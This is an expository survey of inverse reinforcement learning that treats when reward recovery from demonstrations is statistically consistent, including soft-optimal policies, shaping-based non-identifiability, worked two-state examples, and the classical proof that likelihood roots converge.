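# Statistical Consistency of Reward Recovery from Demonstrations

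## What does it mean to recover a reward consistently?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone was trying to achieve from a record of their behaviour. The person is usually a skilled "expert", and their goal is represented by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the IRL problem for an expert who behaves optimally. Much of the later work allows the expert to make mistakes, which turns IRL into a statistical estimation problem in which the analyst tries to identify the reward function that generated the data.

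An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the data accumulate. For reward recovery, this means that the estimated reward converges to the one the expert was pursuing as more demonstrations from that expert are recorded. This sometimes happens, but specifying when requires a precise account of where the demonstrations come from.

### Decision processes and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states s, a set of actions a and a distribution I(s₀) over starting states. It also has a transition distribution T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. For a car, the state might include its position and speed and the positions of nearby cars, and the actions might be steering and braking.

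A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is one recorded sequence of states and actions: one drive, say. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write its probability as a product over time steps:

p(τ) = I(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The reward r(s, a) could be any function of state and action, but in practice the analyst picks a family r(s, a; θ), in which a vector of numbers θ, the reward parameter, determines the function. The most common family is linear, meaning the reward is a weighted sum of features φ(s, a), such as speed or distance to the next car, and θ contains the weights. The value of θ that generated the data is θ*, the number of trajectories is n, and the estimate of θ* is θ̂.

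### Why bother with the reward?

Behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded states and actions by supervised learning, can copy an expert in the expert's own setting without a reward. Recovering the reward is useful when the setting changes. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track, while the learned controller has to work on city streets. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. Economists want rewards for much the same reason. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) mentions a marketing analyst who studies past purchases to predict how customers will respond to a new offer.

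An experiment in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the effect. In RecSim, a simulated recommender system, the experimenters increasingly suppressed each task's favourite genre, which pushed policies into situations that the demonstrations rarely covered. Behaviour cloning was competitive before the change and got worse as the change grew. The proposed IRL method's return stayed roughly flat, with an estimated slope of +2.6 percentage points for each extra 0.1 of off-support mass (the share of behaviour outside the original data) and a 95% interval from −3.2 to 8.3. IQ-Learn, a rival method that yields a reward only implicitly, lost 17.1 points for the same increase. It seems that the recovered reward has to be close to the right one for a method to hold up under such changes. RecSim was a favourable setting for this test, though. In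 the experimenters' two other environments, ordinary trajectories already exposed the features that mattered, and plausible changes of dynamics did not produce a comparably clean test.

Safety is another reason to recover rewards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats aligning a robot's goals with a person's as a game in which the robot does not initially know the person's reward.

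### The soft-optimal policy

To learn θ from behaviour, the analyst needs a model of how rewards lead to actions. A model in which the expert always acts optimally is too brittle, because any suboptimal action in the data then has probability zero under the true reward.

The standard replacement, which Gleave and Toyer credit to Ziebart, is the soft-optimal policy. It maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus, which pays the expert for keeping its choices random. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, three formulas define the policy, working backwards from the last step:

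Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a; θ) + γ E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

Q is the value of taking action a now and acting soft-optimally afterwards. The expectation is over the next state s′, drawn from T, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At the final step there is no future, so Q is just the reward. V is the value of being in state s before choosing an action. Its formula, the "log-sum-exp", is a smooth approximation to the maximum that exceeds the largest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Subtracting V in the last line makes the action probabilities sum to 1. Actions with higher Q are exponentially more likely, and no action has probability zero.

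Suppose the last step offers two actions with rewards 1 and 0. Then V = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, and the expert takes the better action with probability exp(1 − 1.31) ≈ 0.73. One step earlier, with γ = 1, the expert chooses between moving to this state for no immediate reward (Q ≈ 1.31) and stopping with a reward of 1 (Q = 1). A strict optimiser would be indifferent, but the soft-optimal expert moves on with probability 0.58 because the entropy bonus adds value to a state where it still has a choice.

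When the process has no last step, the time subscripts disappear and the first two formulas become a pair of equations to solve. Kang proves that for γ < 1 they have exactly one bounded solution, because each pass through them multiplies the gap between any two candidate Q functions by at most γ, so repeated passes converge. With or without a last step, each θ gives exactly one policy, so we can define a likelihood.

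Econometricians derive the same model from different assumptions and call it dynamic discrete choice. Their agent picks the best action after a private random shock to each action's payoff, instead of randomising, and the analyst never sees the shocks. Kang shows that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, Q and the choice probabilities are identical to those above. A record of states and actions therefore cannot show whether the agent randomises or responds to hidden shocks. This equivalence is useful because econometricians have studied the model's statistics since the 1980s. Kang credits Rust (1987) with the classical proof that maximum likelihood is consistent for this model.

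### The likelihood and the score equation

Take n independent trajectories from the same expert and write i for the trajectory number. The log of their joint probability splits into three sums:

Σᵢ log I(s₀ⁱ) + Σᵢ Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁ⁱ | sₜⁱ, aₜⁱ) + Σᵢ Σₜ log πₜ(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ; θ)

How a car responds to the brake does not depend on what the driver wants. If the same holds for the starting states, the first two sums do not depend on θ, so maximising the whole likelihood over θ means maximising the third sum alone. Maximum-likelihood IRL chooses θ by maximising this third sum. If drivers choose their starting points partly because of the preferences under study, dropping the first sum loses information, but what remains is still a valid likelihood for the actions given the states.

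The problem still depends on the transition distribution T through Q, which includes an expectation over the next state, so the analyst must either know T or estimate it first.

Some papers, including *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), multiply the term for step t by γᵗ. Gleave and Toyer note that the result is no longer a normalised probability. The weighting does not by itself prevent consistency, because the term for each step still has its highest average at θ*.

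Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives the score equation:

Σᵢ Σₜ ∇θ log πₜ(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ; θ) = 0

A root is a value of θ that solves the likelihood equation, which sets the gradient of the log-likelihood to zero. If the log-likelihood is differentiable and reaches its maximum at an interior point of the parameter space, that point is a root. But a root can also be a minimum or a saddle point.

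### Consistent in what?

The estimate θ̂ is weakly consistent if, for every ε > 0, the probability that θ̂ lies further than ε from θ* goes to zero as n grows. It is strongly consistent if θ̂ converges to θ* with probability 1. Strong consistency implies weak consistency. Ferguson, in *Strong Consistency of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates*, requires the convergence to hold for every θ* in the parameter space. Without that requirement, an estimator that ignored the data and always returned 1.1 would be consistent whenever the true value was 1.1.

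These definitions concern the parameter, but a paper on IRL may instead address whether the reward function r(s, a; θ̂) converges to the true reward function, or only whether the predicted behaviour converges to the expert's. If rewards and policies vary continuously with θ, convergence of the parameter implies the other two.

An estimator can recover the reward function consistently without recovering its parameters consistently. If the reward is written as (θ₁ + θ₂)φ(s, a), the data may determine the sum, and with it the reward function, but not θ₁ and θ₂ separately. A more serious problem is that recovering the behaviour does not guarantee recovering the reward, because a better parameterization does not fix this. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, stress that although each reward has a unique soft-optimal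 policy, many rewards share the same one. The standard way to produce such rewards is potential shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state.

The expert's behaviour is therefore easier to recover than the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that the expert's policy has a simple consistent estimator. With finitely many states, one can estimate the policy from the proportion of times the expert chose each action in each state. These proportions converge to the policy in every state the expert keeps returning to, and calculating them doesn't require the reward.

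Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure behaviour and reward recovery separately. For behaviour they use a divergence between the expert's distribution of trajectories and the predicted one, and for reward recovery they use a weighted distance between θ̂ and its target. The weights come from the curvature of the loss, so a direction of θ that leaves behaviour unchanged gets weight zero, and an error in that direction adds nothing to the distance. Their main theorem assumes that no such directions exist. Villin and colleagues point out that where they do exist, no number of trajectories from the same environment will estimate the reward along them.

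Which target matters depends on how the reward will be used. Convergence of behaviour is enough for imitation in the original environment, but it may not be enough for the city streets, because two rewards that lead to the same driving on the test track can lead to different driving elsewhere.

### More data or more computing

Consistency is a property of an estimator, such as the maximiser of the likelihood, and doesn't guarantee that anyone can find that maximiser. In Rust's original algorithm, an outer loop proposes values of θ, and for each one an inner loop solves the soft recursion from scratch. Kang says, "This is the right thing to do, statistically; the problem is doing it." A grid with ten cells along each of six state dimensions has a million states, and the inner loop must sweep over all of them many times for every θ.

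Zeng and colleagues avoid the nested loops by alternating one improvement of the policy with one step on θ. Their "finite-time guarantee" says that the algorithm gets within ε of a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, after on the order of 1/ε² updates. The guarantee concerns the number of updates rather than the number of trajectories, so it would hold even for a data set too small to be informative. For a general reward family, the stationary point also need not be the maximum.

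Zeng and colleagues show that the problem is concave when rewards are linear, so every stationary point is a global maximum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that maximum-likelihood IRL is in general not a convex problem when transitions are random. These results are compatible because they concern different functions. The expected log-likelihood, which an analyst with unlimited data would have, is concave. The log-likelihood of a finite sample may not be, because the recorded transitions do not match T exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for that case.

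### An example with two actions

In the smallest interesting case every question above has a clean answer. There is one state and one step. Action 1 has reward θ and action 2 has reward 0. With no future to consider, Q equals the reward, V = log(1 + e^θ), and the expert takes action 1 with probability

e^θ / (1 + e^θ)

Let θ* = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Then e^θ* = 3, and the expert takes action 1 with probability 3/4.

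The analyst does not know this and sees only n choices, a share p̂ of which are action 1. The log-likelihood is n[p̂θ − log(1 + e^θ)]. Setting its derivative to zero gives the score equation

p̂ = e^θ / (1 + e^θ)

which asks for the θ whose predicted share equals the observed share. Solving for θ gives θ̂ = ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)). The second derivative is negative everywhere, so for any p̂ strictly between 0 and 1 this root is the only one, and it is the maximum.

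| Observed share p̂ | Root θ̂ | Error θ̂ − θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.405 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.847 | −0.251 |
| 0.74 | 1.046 | −0.053 |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 0 |
| 0.76 | 1.153 | +0.054 |
| 0.80 | 1.386 | +0.288 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | +1.099 |

With 100 trajectories, the standard error of p̂ is about 0.043, so a share of 0.70 or 0.80 would not be unusual. With 10,000, it is about 0.004, and p̂ will nearly always fall between 0.74 and 0.76. As the number of trajectories grows, p̂ converges to 0.75 with probability 1 by the strong law of large numbers. The function ln(p / (1 − p)) is continuous at 0.75, so θ̂ converges to ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, also with probability 1, which makes the estimator strongly consistent. The reward function and the predicted behaviour converge along with the parameter, since each determines the others here.

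The argument used an explicit formula for the root, which is rarely available in larger problems. *DIML* (2026), a paper on inferring the payoff rules behind the behaviour of learning agents, states a theorem that needs no such formula for the conditional logit model, which includes this example. The theorem assumes independent data from the model itself, a closed and bounded parameter space, a loss that is continuous in θ and has an integrable bound, and an expected loss with a single minimum at θ*. The maximum-likelihood estimate then converges in probability to θ*. The example meets these conditions if θ is restricted to, for instance, the interval from −10 to 10.

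In larger problems the argument can break in several places:

- Different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Adding 5 to the reward of both actions changes no probability, which is why the example holds action 2 at 0. With many states there are far more changes of this kind.
- The score equation may have no root. If every trajectory shows action 1, then p̂ = 1 and the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows.
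- It may have several roots, with only some of them anywhere near θ*.
- The analyst may get the partition function Z wrong. This is the normalising sum that turns exponentiated rewards into probabilities. Here it is just 1 + e^θ, but over whole trajectories it can have too many terms to add up, and a poor approximation moves the root.
- The model of the expert may be wrong. If the expert in the example put a weight of 2 on entropy while the analyst assumed 1, θ̂ would converge to half of θ*, and more data would only make the analyst surer of it.

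## Which rewards can demonstrations tell apart?

Suppose two different parameter values, θ₁ and θ₂, give the same distribution of trajectories. An estimate depends only on the recorded trajectories, so it also has the same distribution under both. If it converges to θ₁ when θ₁ is true, it also converges to θ₁ when θ₂ is true, and more data will not correct the error. Consistency therefore requires identifiability, the property that different parameter values give different distributions of trajectories. The usual consistency theorem for maximum likelihood assumes this property.

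Demonstrations from a single environment with no fixed last step can't uniquely determine an unrestricted reward function, even if the analyst knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the expert's exact policy. But the ambiguity has a simple form, so the analyst can check whether a given family of rewards avoids it.

### One free number per state

The formula for the soft-optimal policy gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and moving terms around gives

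r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where the expectation is over the next state after action a. Enough data will reveal π and T, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V could be anything. For every function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the policy π with v as its value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

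To check this, we substitute the reward into the soft recursion and guess that V = v. Then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s). The log-sum-exp of Q over actions is v(s) plus the log of the summed action probabilities. The probabilities sum to 1, so the result is v(s) and the guess solves the recursion. For γ < 1 the recursion has only one bounded solution, so v is the value function. The policy is then exp(Q − V) = π.

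Counting gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, a tabular reward (one with a separate number for each state and action) has 40 numbers. The policy has only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state sum to 1. The 10 missing numbers are the values of v.

Any two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ by w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] for some function w. This difference is potential shaping with −w as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves ordinary optimal policies in every environment. Cao and colleagues show that, for soft-optimal policies in one fixed environment, no other change to the reward preserves the policy. We can call the set of rewards that fit a policy a shaping equivalence class.

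The simplest member of the class has v = 0, which makes the reward log π(a | s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses it as a stand-in for the true reward. An expert with this reward gains nothing by planning, because every state is worth zero, so it would behave the same way under any discount factor γ and any dynamics. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't reveal γ or distinguish an expert who plans ahead from one who likes the actions a planner would take for their own sake.

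Without the entropy bonus, demonstrations distinguish fewer rewards. If the expert always takes the single best action, the data show which action is best but not by how much, and a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others would fit all the demonstrations.

### A loan that changes nothing

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always succeed. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the reward is r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂. The first feature, φ₁, is 1 for switching and 0 for staying. The second, φ₂, is 0.9 for switching from A to B, −0.1 for staying in B, −1 for switching from B to A, and 0 for staying in A.

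| State and action | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| A, switch | 1 | 0.9 |
| B, stay | 0 | −0.1 |
| B, switch | 1 | −1 |

An analyst could easily include φ₂ in good faith, but for an expert with this discount factor, it adds exactly zero to the discounted return of a trip from A into B and back. Moving into B and straight out again gives 0.9 immediately and −1 one step later, which is discounted to −0.9. Staying one extra step gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.81 × 1 = 0. φ₂ is a shaping term because it equals γh(s′) − h(s), with h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 1.

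Solving the soft recursion gives V(B) = V(A) − θ₂, and the expert switches with probability e^θ₁ / (1 + e^θ₁) in both states, whatever θ₂ is. If m of N recorded steps are switches, the log-likelihood is

mθ₁ − N log(1 + e^θ₁)

and θ₂ has dropped out. The estimate of θ₁ is consistent, just as in the earlier example with one state. The likelihood is flat along θ₂, and a gradient method will return whatever value of θ₂ it started from.

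### Testing a family of rewards

For linear rewards, the parameter is identifiable if no linear combination of the features is a shaping term, except the one with all weights zero. With finitely many states and actions, this can be checked by computing the rank of a matrix. The matrix has a row for each state-action pair, a column for each feature, and a column for each state. A state's column contains the shaping term for the w that equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The parameter is identifiable if all the columns are linearly independent. With 10 states and 4 actions, the matrix has 40 rows and 10 state columns, so this condition can hold for at most 30 features.

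Demonstrations can never determine the weight on a constant feature, because a reward of 1 on every step is the shaping term for w = 1/(1 − γ). Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*. An agent collects coins on a 6-by-6 grid, and its reward is an S-shaped function of the number of coins. The function has three parameters, and the third is added to the reward everywhere, so changing it leaves the likelihood of the demonstrations exactly the same. Their search method handles this by mapping parameters that imply the same behaviour to a single point.

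This reward family is not linear in its parameters. For such families, the condition must be that no two different parameter values give rewards that differ by a shaping term.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach an equivalent test for linear rewards through the curvature of the loss. They study min-max IRL, which chooses θ so that the soft-optimal policy's expected features match the expert's average features. The loss is J(θ) − θ·φ̄, where J(θ) is the highest expected reward plus entropy that any policy can achieve, and φ̄ is the average feature total in the demonstrations. The second term is linear in θ, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) depends only on J. With entropy weight 1 it is

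H(θ) = Σₜ E[Aₜ Aₜᵀ]

Here Aₜ is a vector with one entry per feature. Each entry is the amount of that feature the agent expects to collect from now on, given the action it has just chosen, minus the amount it expected before choosing. The curvature along a direction ξ is zero when ξ·Aₜ is zero at every step, so no choice of action changes the expected total of the combination of features weighted by ξ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this happens exactly when the combination is a shaping term, ignoring situations that no trajectory reaches. The kernel of the Hessian, which is the set of directions with zero curvature, is therefore the set of directions that the data can't identify.

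They also prove that the kernel is the same at every θ, even though the Hessian isn't. All soft-optimal policies give every action positive probability, so they can all reach the same situations, and whether a combination of features is a shaping term doesn't depend on the reward it is added to. The loan example shows the pattern. If p is the probability of switching, the curvature per step along θ₁ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ₁ = 0 and about 0.19 at θ₁ = ln 3. Along θ₂ it is zero at both. (Their theorem is for a finite horizon, so the loan would have to be settled at the last step.)

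This lets an analyst run the test before recording any demonstrations. At θ = 0, if every state has the same number of actions, the soft-optimal policy chooses uniformly at random and is easy to simulate. If the Hessian there has no zero eigenvalue, the family is identifiable everywhere. A family with a very small eigenvalue still passes, but the small value suggests that the data may provide little information about θ along the corresponding eigenvector. The eigenvalue could be quite different at θ*.

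### Adding a second environment

Shaping terms depend on the discount factor and the dynamics, so a change of reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment may affect it in another. Suppose a second expert has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. The loan now benefits the expert, who receives 0.9 today and values the repayment at only 0.5. With θ₁ = ln 3 and θ₂ = 2, this expert switches from A to B with probability 0.85 and from B to A with probability 0.61. Both probabilities would be 0.75 if θ₂ were zero.

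Cao and colleagues give a general condition for this to work. Each expert's policy yields a formula for the same reward, so the two formulas must agree:

log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] = log π̃(a | s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[ṽ(s′)]

The tildes mark the second environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 linear equations in 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equations without the two log terms hold only when v or ṽ is constant. For such a pair, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that some reward fits both.

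*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the failure in terms of shaping. Recovery is impossible if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same new reward. This happens, for example, when actions don't affect the next state in either environment. The equations without the log terms are then identical for every action, which leaves 10 equations for 20 unknowns. A different second environment is therefore enough only if the consequences of the actions differ in the right way.

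Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. Cao and colleagues point out that solving the equations may amplify errors in the analyst's policy estimates. They suggest looking at the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second smallest (the smallest is always zero because of the constant). In the loan example, adding a second expert with a discount factor of 0.89 would formally identify θ₂, but the effect on behaviour would be tiny.

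*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same design. It requires two experts with the same reward and known discount factors, which seems a strong assumption about people. An impatient driver may also enjoy speed more than a patient one, in which case their rewards differ.

### When the task has a last step

If the task ends at a known time, one environment can be enough. In the loan example, an expert who moves into B on the last step never repays the 0.9. With θ₁ = ln 3 and θ₂ = 2, the probability of that last move is 0.95 instead of 0.75, so behaviour now depends on θ₂.

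This assumes that the reward function is the same at every step and that the analyst knows what the expert receives at the end. A hidden final penalty of θ₂ for finishing in B would make the loan neutral again. If the reward can vary freely over time, Cao and colleagues show that the old ambiguity remains, with v now a function of both time and state.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case with deterministic transitions and a single starting state. In the simpler case where γ = 1, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so comparing the probabilities of two trajectories gives the difference between their totals. They call recovering these differences "weak identifiability". "Strong identifiability" means recovering the reward of every state-action pair up to one common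 constant, which requires working back from the totals to the individual rewards.

That step fails if the environment always alternates between two groups of states. Every trajectory visits the first group at the same times, so a bonus for being there raises every trajectory's total reward by the same amount. The general condition uses a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. Kim and colleagues prove that, when every node can reach every other, strong identifiability holds at some horizon if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. If some starting node can reach all nodes in exactly T₀ steps, a horizon of 2T₀ is long enough.

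A single action that leaves the state unchanged makes such a graph aperiodic. For a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from how they move through a maze with cheese and traps, Kim and colleagues recommend letting the mice stand still, which is an action of this kind.

Random transitions can prevent even weak identifiability. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. No action makes the agent more likely to reach that state, so it acts at random, just as it would if all states had the same reward.

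Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and any known final reward. Each possible sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted time spent in each state. If the process can reach every state at the given horizon, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when these lists span as many dimensions as there are states. In the counterexample, every sequence gives the same list, so the lists span only one dimension.

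These results are of limited help with recorded human behaviour because they require the expert to plan for the same ending that the analyst assumes, and a driver's plans don't end when the recording does. With discounting, an ending far in the future also has little influence on current choices, so most steps in a long trajectory would contain little information about the missing numbers.

### Restricting or normalising the reward

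An analyst with one environment and no known ending can still restrict the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state. Two such rewards can fit the same policy only if they differ by a shaping term that is the same for every action. The supplement to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions w whose expected next value E[w(s′)] doesn't depend on the action. With deterministic transitions, we can check this by linking any two states that can be reached in one step from the same state. The condition holds if the links connect all the states.

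Another option is to normalise the reward, for example by setting it to zero for one action in every state. van der Laan and colleagues cover a broader class of constraints, in which the analyst picks a reference policy and fixes the average reward under it in each state. Fixing one action's reward is a special case, and so is making the rewards in each state sum to zero. Exactly one reward in the shaping class meets each such constraint. If two did, they would differ by a shaping term that averages to zero under the reference policy in every state, so w would equal γ times its expected next value under that policy. When w is bounded and γ < 1, this is possible only if w = 0, so the two rewards are the same.

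Economists had worked out the corresponding result for dynamic discrete choice much earlier. Magnac and Thesmar showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that choice data alone don't determine the payoffs. Once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden shocks and the payoffs of one reference action, the data determine the payoffs of all the others. Fixing the reference action's payoff in each state removes the one unknown per state that the policy leaves.

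A zero payoff may be reasonable for an action like not buying anything. But if the analyst picks zero for convenience, the estimate converges to a reward that may not be the expert's. In the loan example, setting the reward for staying to zero forces θ₂ = 0. If the true value is θ₂ = 2, the normalised reward predicts the first expert's behaviour perfectly, but for the impatient expert it predicts a switching probability of 0.75 in both states, when the true values are 0.85 and 0.61.

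van der Laan and colleagues show that shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the data determine the difference in value between any two policies even without a normalisation. This holds only under the original dynamics and discount factor.

Demonstrations also can't separate the scale of the reward from the entropy weight α. The policy is exp((Q − V)/α), and dividing r, Q and V by α gives the same policy with weight 1, so the data determine only r/α. If one driver's estimated weight on speed is twice another's, the first driver may care more about speed or may choose less randomly. Ratios between components of θ are unaffected because α cancels. All of this assumes that the expert follows the soft-optimal model. If the expert's decision procedure is also unknown, more rewards fit the demonstrations.

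### Neural-network rewards

When the reward is a neural network, θ contains the network's weights, which are not identifiable even if the analyst observes the reward directly. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent orderings. If the units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs as they are, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also preserves the function.

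Rescaling produces a curve of equally good parameters, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along that curve. Swapping generally produces a separate, distant point, which the Hessian can't detect. For nonlinear families, a Hessian without zero eigenvalues therefore doesn't prove identifiability.

A consistency claim for such a model has to be about the function r(s, a; θ̂) instead of the weights. But a flexible network can also represent shaping terms, so without one of the restrictions above, the data don't determine the function either. They can determine only its equivalence class, the set of rewards that differ from it by a shaping term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat each class as one object and prove that the classes correspond one-to-one with soft-optimal policies.

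Each class of rewards that demonstrations cannot tell apart has its own log π, so an estimated reward approaches the right class exactly when its log π approaches the expert's. With an unrestricted reward and a single environment without a known ending, consistent IRL therefore recovers no more than consistent behaviour cloning. If the reward learned on the test track also predicts how people will drive on city streets, it does so because of the analyst's assumptions about its form.

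## When does a root of the score equation converge to the true reward?

Identifiability allows a consistent estimator to exist but doesn't guarantee that a given estimator is consistent. Many IRL algorithms follow the gradient of the log-likelihood until it reaches zero, so they return a root of the score equation. The two-action example had an explicit formula for its root, but most problems don't, so we need a way to prove that the root converges to the true reward without one.

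Such an argument goes back to Harald Cramér's *Mathematical Methods of Statistics* (1946), and the usual modern reference is chapter 6 of Lehmann and Casella's *Theory of Point Estimation*. Some IRL papers rely on it directly. For example, *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) cites Lehmann and Casella to support a consistency theorem about games.

### The theorem with one parameter

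Let θ be a single number and write p(τ; θ) for the probability of trajectory τ. The theorem has five hypotheses:

- **Independent data.** The n trajectories are independent draws from p(τ; θ*).
- **Identifiability.** Different values of θ give different distributions of trajectories.
- **Common support.** The set of trajectories with positive probability is the same for every θ.
- **Interior point.** The parameter space contains an open interval around θ*.
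- **Differentiability.** p(τ; θ) is differentiable in θ on that interval.

Then, with probability tending to 1 as n grows, the score equation has a root θ̂ near θ*, and these roots converge in probability to θ*. *Maximum Likelihood Method* (2022), a set of statistics notes, lists nearly the same hypotheses but requires differentiability on the whole parameter space. The proof in *Large Sample and Asymptotic Results*, a set of lecture notes from McGill University, uses differentiability only near θ*.

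The proof starts by comparing θ* with one other fixed value θ. The average advantage of θ* in log-likelihood is

(1/n) Σᵢ log [p(τᵢ; θ*) / p(τᵢ; θ)]

By the law of large numbers, this average converges to its expected value, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p(τ; θ*) to p(τ; θ). The KL divergence is positive whenever the two distributions differ. To see this, let X be the inverted ratio p(τ; θ) / p(τ; θ*), with τ drawn from p(τ; θ*). The mean of X is the sum of p(τ; θ) over all possible trajectories, which is 1. By identifiability, X is not constant, and the logarithm is strictly concave, so the mean of log X is below log 1 = 0. The likelihood at θ* therefore exceeds the likelihood at θ with probability tending to 1.

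We make this comparison with both θ* − a and θ* + a, for a small distance a. The chance that either comparison fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, which both go to zero. When both succeed, the likelihood is higher at θ* than at either end of the interval. Since the likelihood is continuous, it has a maximum on the closed interval, and that maximum can't be at an end. The derivative is zero there, so the score equation has a root within a of θ*. Since a can be as small as we like, this proves the theorem.

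The same argument with the strong law of large numbers gives a slightly stronger result. For each a, with probability 1, the score equation has a root within a of θ* for all large enough n.

In the example with two actions and θ* = ln 3, take a = 0.5. Both comparisons hold when the observed share p̂ of action 1 is between 0.699 and 0.793, which happens with probability of about 75% for 100 trajectories and 99.9% for 1,000. The comparisons are sufficient but not necessary for the root to be within 0.5 of θ*, which is true for any p̂ between 0.645 and 0.832.

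### Why several parameters need more

On a line, two points separate θ* from everything further away. In a plane, this takes a closed curve, such as a circle around θ*, which has infinitely many points. The law of large numbers applies at any finite set of these points simultaneously, but not at the whole circle, because the required sample size may vary from point to point and may have no upper bound.

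Checking finitely many points is not enough, as this function shows:

f(x, y) = 0.1(x + y) − (x − y)²

The function f equals 0 at the origin, −0.9 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −1.1 at (−1, 0) and (0, −1). From any point, f rises at a constant rate in the direction (1, 1), so its gradient is never zero. If f were a log-likelihood, its score equation would have no root. Yet if we checked only those four points, we would expect a maximum near the origin, because the ridge along x = y passes between them.

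Kraft and LeCam (1956), in *A Remark on the Roots of the Maximum Likelihood Equation*, call direct proofs that roots exist "unwieldy in more than one dimension". The textbooks get through by adding conditions on higher derivatives. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences' article *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006) gives the full list for Cramér's theorem with several parameters. It keeps independence, identifiability, common support and an open set around θ*, and adds the following:

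- The density has all third derivatives in θ on the open set.
- The score of a single observation has mean zero, and its covariance matrix, the Fisher information I(θ), is finite and equals minus the expected matrix of second derivatives of the log-density.
- I(θ) is positive definite, so the expected log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction at θ*.
- The third derivatives of the log-density are no larger than some function of the data that doesn't depend on θ and has a finite mean.

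These conditions let us Taylor-expand the change in average log-likelihood from θ* to any point θ on a sphere of radius a around θ*. The linear part is a times an average score that converges to zero. The quadratic part is eventually close to −½(θ − θ*)ᵀ I(θ*) (θ − θ*), which is at most −½λa², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of I(θ*). The cubic part is at most a constant times a³. For small a, the quadratic part eventually outweighs the other two everywhere on the sphere at once, so the likelihood has a local maximum inside.

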